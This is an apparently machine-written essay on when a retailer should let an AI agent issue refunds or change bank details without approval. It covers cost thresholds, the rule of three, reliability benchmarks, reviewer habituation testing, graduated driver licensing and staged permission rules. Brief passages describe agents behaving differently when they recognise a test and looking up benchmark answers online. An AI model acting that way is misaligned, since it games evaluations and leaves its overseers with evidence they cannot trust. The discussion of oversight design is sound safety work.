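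With an agent, the second error mostly wastes staff time and makes customers wait, while the first can lose other people money or compromise their privacy. The presumption should therefore be reversed, so that an agent starts with no permissions and the deployer has to produce evidence for each one. An agent also doesn't need the protection the Act gives to unwise decisions. A manager may cancel an agent's refund simply because she disagrees with it, though she should still treat the customer fairly.

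Under the Act, people deciding for someone who lacks capacity must first consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well. The retailer should do the same, but for a different reason, which is to benefit its customers and staff. If a daily cap prevents as much loss as requiring approval for every refund, the cap is better because fewer people have to wait.

The assessor's job also differs. In *Gillick*, the doctor had one patient and one decision to consider. The retailer has to predict how its agent will handle thousands of future requests, and a vendor that approves a faulty agent may install the same fault in 100 shops. But the retailer can run 1,000 test cases overnight and use all of them to try to trick the agent, which no doctor could do to a patient.

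### Partial legal capacity for AI

Some scholars would nevertheless give AI systems a limited legal status, mainly to settle whom their actions bind and who pays for the damage. Jan-Erik Schirmer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Personality*, draws on *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, a German concept of partial legal capacity that lets an entity have some legal capacities without being a full legal person. He would give AI systems only the capacities that fit their role as sophisticated servants. Because he doubts that German courts would do this under existing law, he suggests a statute stating that AI systems are not persons, which would still let lawmakers add particular capacities later.

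*The Laws of Robots* (Ugo Pagallo, 2013) discusses a digital version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master allowed an enslaved person to manage. People who did business with that person could generally claim against the master up to the value of the fund. A modern owner could set money aside for an AI system's transactions. Customers would know that there was money to claim, and the owner would know the maximum loss.

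The fund's limit is also a weakness, because a loss can exceed it. Suppose the retailer puts £5,000 in the fund. If the agent promises a customer a £400 refund, the customer can collect all of it. But if the agent sends a supplier's £10,000 payment to a thief, the supplier recovers only half, even though the retailer chose to give the agent access to bank details. A capped fund is easier to defend for people who knowingly agreed to it than for a supplier who had no say.

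More recent proposals also separate the parts of legal personhood. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide up to solve particular problems. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders.

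Any of these proposals might make it easier to decide who owes a customer £400, but they would not help the retailer judge whether its agent is good enough to change a supplier's bank details. Similarly, a company director has full legal capacity, but her company may still require a second signature on a £10,000 payment.

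## How much evidence a threshold requires

A functional test gives the shop a count, such as three wrong refunds in 200. To use it, the shop has to know how many mistakes it could accept from an agent that nobody checks, and how many cases it must see before relying on the count. Both numbers depend on what a mistake costs. A small shop can gather enough evidence about refunds in a few weeks, but never enough about changes to suppliers' bank details.

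### When a check costs more than it saves

Let p be the agent's failure rate, L the loss from one failure, c the cost of a check and d the share of failures that a check catches. The average cost of each action to the retailer is then:

- pL if the agent acts alone
- c + (1 − d)pL if a person checks first, because the retailer pays for the check and still bears the failures it misses

Acting alone is cheaper when pL < c + (1 − d)pL. Subtracting (1 − d)pL from both sides leaves dpL < c, so the rule is:

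p < c/(dL)

A check on a refund costs £2 and catches 80% of errors, and each error costs £100. The limit on the error rate is therefore 2/(0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. The shop's agent had an error rate of 1% on an ordinary day, which was within the limit, and 10% during the fraud spike, which was well over it. For bank details, where a mistake costs £10,000, the limit is 0.025%, or one wrong change in 4,000.

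Under this rule, a lower catch rate raises the limit. If staff caught only 20% of wrong refunds, the limit would rise to 10% because the checks would be too poor to be worth £2, even though the agent would be no safer. A retailer that arrives at a high limit should therefore ask whether it could improve the checks, or whether it should use the agent for that job at all. An agent that got 5% of bank details wrong would cost an average of £102 per change even with checks, and a clerk could almost certainly enter the details for less.

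### Losses the rule leaves out

The rule treats L as an average. Recording the wrong bank account for a supplier usually costs the retailer £10,000, but it might cost £500,000 if the supplier is its largest. A small shop could go bankrupt before its losses averaged out to L, so it needs a cap on payments to new accounts as well as a low failure rate.

L also has to include other people's losses, such as the £100 a customer loses when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. If the retailer sets L at zero because it loses nothing itself, any failure rate is acceptable. If it counts the customer's loss, the limit is again 2.5%, and its agent gets 20% of refusals wrong.

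The rule also doesn't account for failures that happen together. If two agents each pay 200 refunds a day, one might get two wrong every day, while the other makes no mistakes for 99 days and then gets all 200 wrong on the hundredth. Both have a failure rate of 1%, but the second loses £20,000 in a day and would probably pass any test during its first three months.

Hsu and colleagues point out that several large banks now build agents on shared internal platforms. If one template gives out credentials that are too broad, every agent built from it has the same fault, and none of their individual Profiles would reveal it. The researchers propose a separate Profile for the platform, which would state that no agent built there can exceed a specified ceiling, a claim that a single counterexample would refute.

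### The rule of three

If an agent fails in 2.5% of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is 0.975 to the power n. For 120 cases, that is about 5%. A shop that sees 120 refunds without an error can therefore rule out a failure rate above 2.5% at the conventional 95% confidence level. More generally, after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

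Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of such a trial should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The shop should likewise ask how thoroughly its reviewers look for failures. If they notice only 80% of failures, an agent that fails 2.5% of the time appears to fail 2% of the time, so the shop needs 3/0.02, or 150, apparently clean cases.

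| Action | Loss per failure | Highest failure rate for acting alone | Clean cases needed if reviewers see every failure | Clean cases needed if they see 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | £100 | 2.5% | 120 | 150 |
| Change bank details | £10,000 | 0.025% | 12,000 | 15,000 |

The shop handles 200 refunds a day, so it could collect 150 in a day. It would do better to spread them over a few weeks, because refunds from a single day may all involve the same promotion or the same late delivery van. Changes to bank details are much rarer. A shop with a dozen suppliers might see three a year, so collecting 15,000 would take 5,000 years. A national chain with 400 changes a year would need more than 37 years, and its vendor would have replaced the agent many times by then.

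The adjustment from 120 to 150 assumes that reviewers miss failures at random. If they always miss one kind of failure, such as the empty boxes, no number of clean cases can show that it is rare.

A test that allows no failures also often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% is well within the 2.5% limit for refunds, but it has only a 30% chance of completing 120 cases without a mistake. A test of 500 cases that allows up to six failures is about as good at rejecting an agent with a 2.5% failure rate, and it passes the 1% agent about three times in four.

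Repeated attempts cause the opposite problem. An agent at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing the 120-case test by luck. If the vendor can try ten times and report the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. The shop should therefore ask to see every attempt.

A company can also require more than 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose the level. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, and, assuming perfect detection, the shop needs 184 clean refunds instead of 120.

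*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies within subgroups, such as patients of different ages. If only ten of the shop's 120 error-free refunds were for gifts, the agent could still be getting up to 26% of gift returns wrong.

### Evidence that nobody can wait for

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem before developers of AI agents did. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death just to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers.

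Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars could require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles of test-driving. Even under aggressive assumptions, the fleets of the time would have taken tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, so developers would need other testing methods.

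Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since crashes are more common. On his reading of the RAND figures, about 1 million miles would show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than other cars, and 100 cars could drive that far in a year. Seat belts and air bags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal, would still be there in a driverless car. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and meet them as often, so a million miles on dry, empty motorways would not be enough.

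The retailer could count attempts to change a supplier's bank details without first phoning the supplier. These should be more common than thefts, because most requests are genuine and most of the attempts would do no harm. As with crashes, the count predicts losses only while the later safeguards still work.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later message to the same mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Its author and colleagues instead asked how far driving a carefully designed car increases the confidence engineers already have in it. This is more realistic, though the author concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. The retailer would have a good basis for initial confidence if its payment system rejected any refund larger than the purchase price, because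 it would then need no sample of refunds to rule out that mistake. A vendor's promise that its model is careful would be a much weaker basis.

### Why an average success rate misleads

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the length of task an agent can complete at a given level of reliability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. The result depends heavily on the level chosen. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, could complete tasks of about 12 hours with 50% reliability, but tasks of little more than one hour with 80% reliability. The shop's refund limit would require 97.5% reliability.

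METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even its 50% estimates, based on about 230 tasks, are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

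Success on long tasks doesn't guarantee success on short ones. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. When it recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% figure almost doubled, to over two hours. A clerk can decide most refunds in a few minutes, so failures on short tasks should matter more to the retailer than the 12-hour figure does. METR's tasks also don't include dealing with angry customers. They are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

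An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on particular cases or at random. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a retailer's agent mishandles every gift return, staff can process those themselves and leave the other returns to the agent, but they can't do this if it fails at random.

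The retailer has to run each test case several times to tell the difference. The repeats don't count as new cases under the rule of three, so running 24 refund requests five times each gives 120 results but still counts as only 24 cases.

### The 2026 reliability tests

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to separate reliability from average success. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers by changing bookings and issuing refunds.

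They ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, broken tools and changed data formats. Their twelve metrics cover four properties:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, each time.
- **Robustness:** whether it still works when wording, tools or formats change.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
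- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

If s is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2s − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because consistency measures only whether the agent gets the same result each time. A separate metric, accuracy, measures whether the agent is right. An earlier version of the consistency formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers corrected it after four readers reported the mistake.

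Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of progress had improved overall reliability only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. This is worrying for a retailer, because customers word their complaints differently.

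The final version added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University reports that accuracy rose noticeably, but that neither of these two was more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA. Results also varied by task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a completion rate of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other.

The claim about small improvements needs some care because the overall reliability score is an average. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But every agent scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement there, while predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84. Recent models have become noticeably better at matching their confidence to their success rate. They have improved less steadily at telling which tasks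 they got wrong, the ability the retailer would need if it wanted the agent to send doubtful refunds to staff.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. A high-severity violation counts four times as much as a low-severity one. That ratio is too small for the retailer, which loses a hundred times as much from a wrong bank account as from a wrong refund.

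On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models committed far fewer violations, and serious ones were rare. However, the researchers used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. By the rule of three, an agent with no violations on 26 tasks could still have a violation rate of about 11% on similar tasks. The results also depend on an AI model's judgment of what counted as a violation, and that model can make mistakes.

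Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting on its own. The cost rule leads to the same conclusion for refunds, where a 10% failure rate is four times the limit.

### Reviewers who stop checking

A low correction rate can mean either that an agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking carefully. This is a particular problem for schemes that promote an agent when people correct it less often, such as the one Weber and Taneja (2026) propose in *The Digital Apprentice*. They acknowledge the problem and recommend planting errors from time to time to see whether reviewers catch them, but their small pilot, scored by an AI judge, didn't test this.

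Hsu and colleagues assign a deployment's permission tier partly by how its reviewers behave. A deployment belongs in T2, where a person approves every material action, only if the approval log shows that people review what they approve. If they approve by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, even if its settings require approval for every action. In T3, the agent does the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. The evidence of review includes how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them exactly what the action will affect.

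Each of these signs is ambiguous on its own. A clerk can properly approve an obvious refund in five seconds, and a good agent should produce few rejections. Calculating how many rejections to expect helps. If the agent gets 1% of 200 daily refunds wrong and staff catch 80% of those errors, they should reject about eight refunds in a five-day week. A week with none would be very unlikely by chance, so either the agent has improved or the staff have stopped checking.

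Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is checking proposals carefully. The system occasionally shows the reviewer a proposal that contains a material mistake, and blocks it before it can take effect. Hsu and colleagues call this habituation testing. The errors have to resemble real ones, because an obvious mistake, such as a £9,000 refund for a pair of socks, would expose only a reviewer who was paying no attention.

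The shop also needs to plant enough of them. If staff catch 16 of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 71% to 87%.

If the catch rate turned out to be 60%, about the rate at which people in Yan's experiment blocked overreach, the shop would need 200 apparently clean refunds to show that the agent was within the 2.5% limit. The shop should then keep the limit it set for competent reviewers and retrain the staff. Putting the new catch rate into the cost rule would raise the limit to 3.3% and make 150 cases enough again, so careless checking would make the agent easier to approve.

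### Easy cases and recognisable tests

Even if the reviewers are careful, the record may cover the wrong cases. If staff handle the difficult returns themselves, 150 refunds without errors show only that the agent can handle the easy ones. A company learns nothing about how an agent would perform on a task it never lets the agent try.

Hsu and colleagues would test an agent on routine and difficult tasks, cases at the edge of its permission, and attempts to make it do something prohibited. They would also test it with broken tools, conflicting instructions, out-of-date data and people who are slow to take over. A coverage record would list the conditions the tests left out. Some requirements would be pass-or-fail, so a high average couldn't make up for a critical failure. For example, a retailer might tolerate six wrong amounts in 500 refunds but not a single refund to a stranger's card.

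A test full of difficult cases makes an agent look worse than it would be in ordinary use, so the retailer has to weight the results by how common each type of return is. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of ordinary returns and 20% of gift returns wrong, and gift returns make up 5% of the total. Its overall failure rate is about 1.5%, which is within the limit. But staff should still check the gift returns, where the failure rate is eight times the limit.

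An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. More test cases wouldn't solve this, because the rule of three holds only if the agent behaves the same way in test cases and live cases.

Small details can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. Researchers at Princeton University found that some file paths in their GAIA tests contained the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents also went straight to a website that held the answers. The researchers removed the name from the paths and blocked the common answer sites. They didn't measure how much an agent's behaviour changed when it recognised the test.

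In March 2026, METR compared models' results on all its tasks with their results on the tasks it had never published. For most models the 50% figure changed little. For Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, when only the unpublished tasks were counted. A few public tasks about optimising software accounted for almost all of the gap. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of work. Even so, the gap shows how much a result can depend on a handful of tasks that a developer could have seen, though it doesn't measure test recognition.

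The retailer can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise. The agent could easily spot a test if every test order belongs to "Test Customer" and arrives at midnight. A better method is to copy real complaints, change the personal details and add them to the live queue with payment blocked. If the agent does much better in the labelled test than in the queue, the retailer should rely on the results from the queue.

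### When the sample will always be too small

When an action is too rare to test thousands of times, the retailer can reduce the cost of a mistake. Suppose its bank holds the first payment to any changed account until the supplier confirms the details. A wrong change might then cost £500 in delays and staff time instead of £10,000. The limit rises to 0.5%, and 750 apparently clean cases are enough if reviewers catch 80% of failures. The national chain could collect that many in about two years, but the small shop would still need 250 years.

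A cap limits the damage if many failures come at once. It is also much easier to test than the agent, because a simple software rule should give the same answer every time. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that acts alone but has a well-tested way to stop safely may be less dangerous than one that depends on an unreliable person to take over.

Simulation can produce 15,000 requests overnight, but they may not be 15,000 different cases. If a script generates them from 30 templates, the agent may be repeating the same 30 decisions with different names. METR has a milder form of this problem, because its tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. It weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. By this rough measure, 15,000 requests from 30 equal templates would count as about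 670. Simulated requests are still useful for finding failures, because even one payment to a thief is informative, however repetitive the other requests are.

Sometimes it makes sense to keep the review. The small shop changes bank details three times a year, so checking every change costs £6 a year. Even if a proper phone call cost ten times as much as an ordinary check, it would hardly be worth looking for a way to avoid it.

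For refunds, the shop can check a sample instead of every one. It still needs to check some because customers complain about refunds they didn't get but rarely report refunds they shouldn't have had. Checking 20 of the 200 daily refunds would cut the cost from £400 to £40 a day. Staff would find about one error every six days at the usual failure rate of 1%, and about eight every five days if the rate rose to 10%.

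## Raising, lowering and expiring permissions: lessons from staged licences

A test can show that the shop's agent is good enough to pay refunds without approval today. The shop still has to decide when the agent may take on harder returns, what should make it need approval again, and how long a test pass should stay valid. Road authorities and teaching hospitals have moved learners through stages for decades, and researchers have studied the effect of staged driving licences on deaths.

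### How graduated driver licensing works

Graduated driver licensing divides a young person's progress to a full licence into three stages:

1. A learner may drive only with a licensed adult in the car.
2. A driver with an intermediate licence may drive alone, but with limits on night driving, on young passengers or on both.
3. A full licence removes those limits.

In the United States, 43 states adopted graduated driver licensing programmes between 1996 and 2007. The limits in the second stage target two conditions that are especially dangerous for young drivers, darkness and a car full of friends. They also apply during the first months of driving alone, when drivers of any age are most likely to crash (Shults, Olsen and Williams, 2015, *Driving Among High School Students*).

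The shop could phase in its agent's refund permissions in the same way. Staff would first approve every refund. The agent could then issue refunds without approval for ordinary returns during working hours, and later for gift returns and in the evenings. Staff should check more refunds just after each expansion of the agent's permissions, when they know least about how it handles the new work.

### Fewer fatal crashes at 16, more at 18

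There is good evidence that staged licences protect the youngest drivers. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies, all of which reported positive findings. In the five that measured overall crashes per head among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5%. The programmes differed too much to combine the results or work out which restrictions helped most.

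Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers*, also looked at what happened after the restrictions ended. They counted drivers aged 16 to 19 involved in fatal crashes in each state and quarter from 1986 to 2007. They compared quarters under a graduated programme with quarters that had none of its main elements. Strong programmes restricted both night driving and passengers, and weaker ones restricted only one of these.

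Their results appear below with those of two reviews that combined earlier studies: *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) and *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Age | 2011 national study: fatal crashes under strong programmes | 2013 review: crashes with injuries or deaths | 2015 review: all crash outcomes |
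|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% fewer (16% to 35% fewer) | 22% fewer | 16% fewer |
| 17 | 9% fewer (17% fewer to 1% more) | 6% fewer | 11% fewer |
| 18 | 12% more (1% to 23% more) | No change | No reliable change |
| 19 | 5% more (2% fewer to 13% more) | Not covered | No reliable change |
| 16 to 19 | 3% fewer (8% fewer to 3% more) | Not covered | Not reported |

The fall at 16 appears in all three. The rise at 18 is much less certain, because its confidence interval almost reaches zero and neither review found a reliable change. But Zhu and colleagues had only four studies of 18-year-olds and left out national studies, so their result doesn't rule out a small rise.

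The rise could cancel most of the benefit. Masten's doctoral dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program* (2011), includes an earlier draft of the national study, which estimates that from 1996 to 2007 the programmes prevented 1,780 fatal crash involvements at ages 16 and 17 and added 1,343 at 18 and 19, a net reduction of 437. On these figures, the programmes delayed rather than prevented about three-quarters of the crashes they seemed to prevent among younger drivers.

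The draft also shows that raw comparisons can mislead. For all four ages together, the fatal crash rate was 47 per 100,000 a year without any of the main restrictions and 30 under strong programmes, or 36% lower. The difference shrank to 3% once the researchers adjusted for existing trends in each state, the season, unemployment, fuel use, adult crash rates and other traffic laws. A shop that introduces permission tiers in the same month as a better model could similarly credit the tiers with improvements that came from the model.

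### Two explanations for the rise at 18

Masten and his co-authors offer two main explanations. In most states the rules stop applying at 18, so teenagers can avoid them by waiting, which would put more complete beginners on the road at that age. Alternatively, teenagers who obey the rules may drive less at 16 and 17, and so reach 18 with less practice.

The data can't separate these explanations. According to *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, there is little reliable information about when young Americans get their licences. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, a study of 136,643 people, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to follow the rules, did better in licence exams than exempt applicants aged 18 to 24. This fits the idea that people who wait are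 less well prepared, but they may also differ in other ways, such as having no car to practise in.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If teenagers are waiting to avoid the rules, a state could extend the rules to older beginners. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) reports that Australian rules typically cover applicants under 25. If the problem is lack of practice, raising the age limit might only move the extra crashes to a later age.

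Both problems could arise with the refund agent. Suppose the shop restricts each agent only for the first 90 days after installation. A manager who dislikes the restrictions could install an agent, leave it idle until they expire and then switch it on with full permission. The restrictions should end when the agent has handled enough cases well, however long that takes.

The shop would create the second problem if it kept its agent on ordinary returns for three months and then gave it full permission at once. If it counted only errors from the restricted stage, it would miss any later mistakes on gift returns. It should add one kind of return at a time, and also count the errors made after each promotion when it judges the scheme.

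Masten's dissertation gives another reason not to rely on time served. For every part of a graduated licensing programme except required hours of supervised driving, at least one version was associated with fewer fatal crashes among all drivers aged 16 to 19. Practice may still help, since learners may not complete the hours the rule requires. Masten and colleagues make the same point about curfews, which can't be expected to work unless drivers know about them and the police enforce them.

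### Trainee doctors and the next patient

Driving licences treat driving as one skill. Medicine has a closer parallel to permissions for separate tasks. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed dividing a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", units of work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is ready. Giving a routine anaesthetic could be one. For each activity, the trainee has one of five levels of supervision:

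1. Watch, but don't do it.
2. Do it with a supervisor in the room.
3. Do it with a supervisor close enough to come quickly.
4. Do it without supervision.
5. Supervise more junior trainees.

A trainee can therefore be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another, just as the shop's agent can pay refunds on its own but needs staff approval for any change to bank details.

Level 3 is hard to copy for AI agents because an agent can finish a payment before anyone has read the alert, whereas a consultant down the corridor can reach a patient in time to help. The shop can still have something like level 3 because it holds each refund for a day. Without the hold, it would have to choose between approving each refund and letting the agent act alone.

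Supervisors seem to give more consistent ratings when they judge how much supervision a trainee needs than when they use an ordinary performance scale. *Can I leave the theatre?* (Weller et al., 2014) analysed 338 assessments that scored trainee anaesthetists both ways. The supervision scores were much more reliable, and allowing for the difficulty of the case improved their reliability further.

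Reliable ratings don't show that patients were safer, though, and a supervisor's bias or readiness to trust can still affect a decision. The shop can borrow the question by asking its staff whether they would let the agent handle a similar return alone. It should still count errors, because a clerk may trust an agent just because it writes well.

### The Digital Apprentice rule

Weber and Taneja turn staged trust into a formula. Their Digital Apprentice has a separate tier for each skill:

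| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe people at work | Guides it |
| L0 | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Produce work intended for use | Approves it before it has any outside effect |
| L2 | Act alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

The agent can't promote itself. It enters L0 when a person allows it to, after a period of observation. To rise from L0 to L1, or from L1 to L2, it must pass a test on its recent work, which the system divides into separate blocks, called windows, of equal size. The correction rate ρ is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. Promotion requires all of the following:

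- **Improvement:** ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **A low rate:** ρ is no higher than a set limit.
- **Quality:** if the company has a validated way to score outputs automatically, a set share of them reach a minimum score.
- **Authorisation:** a person approves the promotion, and the system records it.

The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises above a second limit, or if its inputs look too different from those it has handled before. To regain the tier, it has to meet all the conditions again, including fresh authorisation.

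This asymmetry is sensible, because an unnecessary demotion mostly costs staff time. The promotion conditions work less well.

### What happens when the rule meets real numbers

If promotion requires an agent's correction rate to fall, an agent that makes no mistakes from the start can never be promoted, because its rate is already zero. Agents that make very few mistakes have nearly the same problem.

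Weber and Taneja leave the window size and the limit open. Suppose the shop chooses windows of 50 refunds and a limit of 4%, which allows two corrections. Assume that staff notice every error, errors are independent and the agent isn't getting better or worse. The table shows the agent's chance of meeting the conditions in any one window, ignoring the quality score and authorisation.

| True error rate | Meets the 4% limit | Meets the limit and "improves" |
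|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 99.8% | 18% |
| 1% | 99% | 27% |
| 4% | 68% | 36% |
| 8% | 23% | 19% |

When both conditions apply, an agent that gets 8% of refunds wrong is slightly more likely to qualify than one that gets 0.5% wrong, and an agent that gets 4% wrong is more likely to qualify than either. None of these agents is improving. Their measured error rates fall by chance, and a higher rate has more room to fall.

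Dropping the improvement condition fixes that problem, but the window is still too small. An agent with a true error rate of 8% meets the limit in about 23% of windows. The shop handles 200 refunds a day, or four windows, so an agent this bad has about a 64% chance of qualifying by the end of its first day.

The authorisation step could prevent the promotion, but only if the manager sees more than the latest window, in which staff corrected two refunds out of 50. The whole day's record would probably contain about 16 corrections, and seeing it would make her much less likely to approve.

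A better rule for the shop would use its existing larger test, which allows at most six mistakes in 500 refunds. An agent that makes mistakes on 8% of refunds would almost never pass, and the test takes only two and a half days. The shop could replace the improvement condition with a check that recent results are not worse than earlier ones by more than chance would explain.

The rule also counts every correction equally. Fixing a spelling mistake in a reply adds as much to ρ as stopping a refund to a stranger's card. A good agent may fail because staff often correct its tone, while one that rarely needs correcting may pass despite one very expensive error. The shop should count only corrections that affect the outcome, and treat the worst errors separately.

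Weber and Taneja's pilot doesn't test any of this. In each comparison, one AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts and another scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical. The mean score was 0.717 when the system could only look up source documents, and 0.957 after it had also learned an expert's methods. On a new topic, the mean fell only to 0.930, although the score for practical advice was just 0.770. A different technique brought the mean back to 0.957.

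These results support tracking each quality separately, because an average can hide a low score on one of them. But Weber and Taneja give no confidence intervals and call the pilot an illustration. They measured the quality of outputs but didn't promote agents under the rule and then count the failures. A company would need that evidence before relying on the rule.

### Noticing when an agent should be demoted

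Deciding whether to demote an agent depends on information about its errors, which becomes scarcer after promotion. At L1, a person reviews everything the agent does, so the correction rate is a useful measure of its errors. At L2, people step in only for exceptions, so errors they don't see go uncorrected. The correction rate would therefore fall on the day of promotion even if the agent's work stayed the same.

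The shop avoids the worst of this by checking 20 of its 200 daily refunds, but sampling slows detection. Filling a window of 50 checks takes two and a half days, during which the agent pays 500 refunds. If its error rate has jumped to 10%, about 50 are wrong, at a cost of £5,000. Weber and Taneja allow overlapping windows for monitoring, which would let the shop update the rate with every check. Their second trigger, for unfamiliar inputs, might also react sooner, but it wouldn't help if the inputs looked normal, as they did when fraudsters returned empty boxes.

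The error limit for demotion should be higher than the limit for promotion. If the shop demoted its agent whenever staff found more than two errors in 50, a good agent with a true error rate of 1% would lose its permission by chance in about one window in 72, and staff would soon learn to treat demotions as false alarms. The worst errors, such as an attempt to pay a stranger's card, should still stop the agent at once.

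Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of a rise in corrections, each of which needs a different response. If the shop has just extended its return period from 30 days to 60, staff will correct refusals that were right last week, and the agent needs the new policy. If a manager has started marking replies more strictly, the shop needs to rescore old replies by the new standard. If the agent itself has deteriorated, the shop should go back to an earlier version and review its work more. Since nobody knows the cause at first, it makes sense to lower the agent's permissions and then investigate.

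### Users who promote their agents without a rule

Many permissions grow without a set formula. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step can refuse the next one and so has little need to interrupt.

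The figures don't show that the extra autonomy was deserved. People who had bad experiences may have stopped long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. Experienced users may also have learned which tasks are safe to hand over, and so be setting permissions by task without writing them down. Programmers can often undo an agent's changes, but the shop can't count on recovering a refund.

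This kind of promotion leaves a company with no clear record of why the agent was given more autonomy. A shop clerk who has watched 300 good refunds may select "always allow", and the setting can remain after she leaves or the vendor changes the model. The shop could let staff give the agent more autonomy within the tier it has earned, and have that permission expire after a month.

### Expiry and retesting

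Hsu and colleagues build expiry into their Agent Reliability Profile. In both of their worked examples, a coding agent and one that sorts financial crime alerts, claims expire after one month or after a material change, whichever comes first. Each Profile also includes a machine-readable invalidation list of the changes that would end the claim early.

| Change that ordinarily voids a Profile | Example at the shop |
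|---|---|
| A new operating context | The agent starts handling orders from France |
| A more consequential kind of action | It can send replies as well as draft them |
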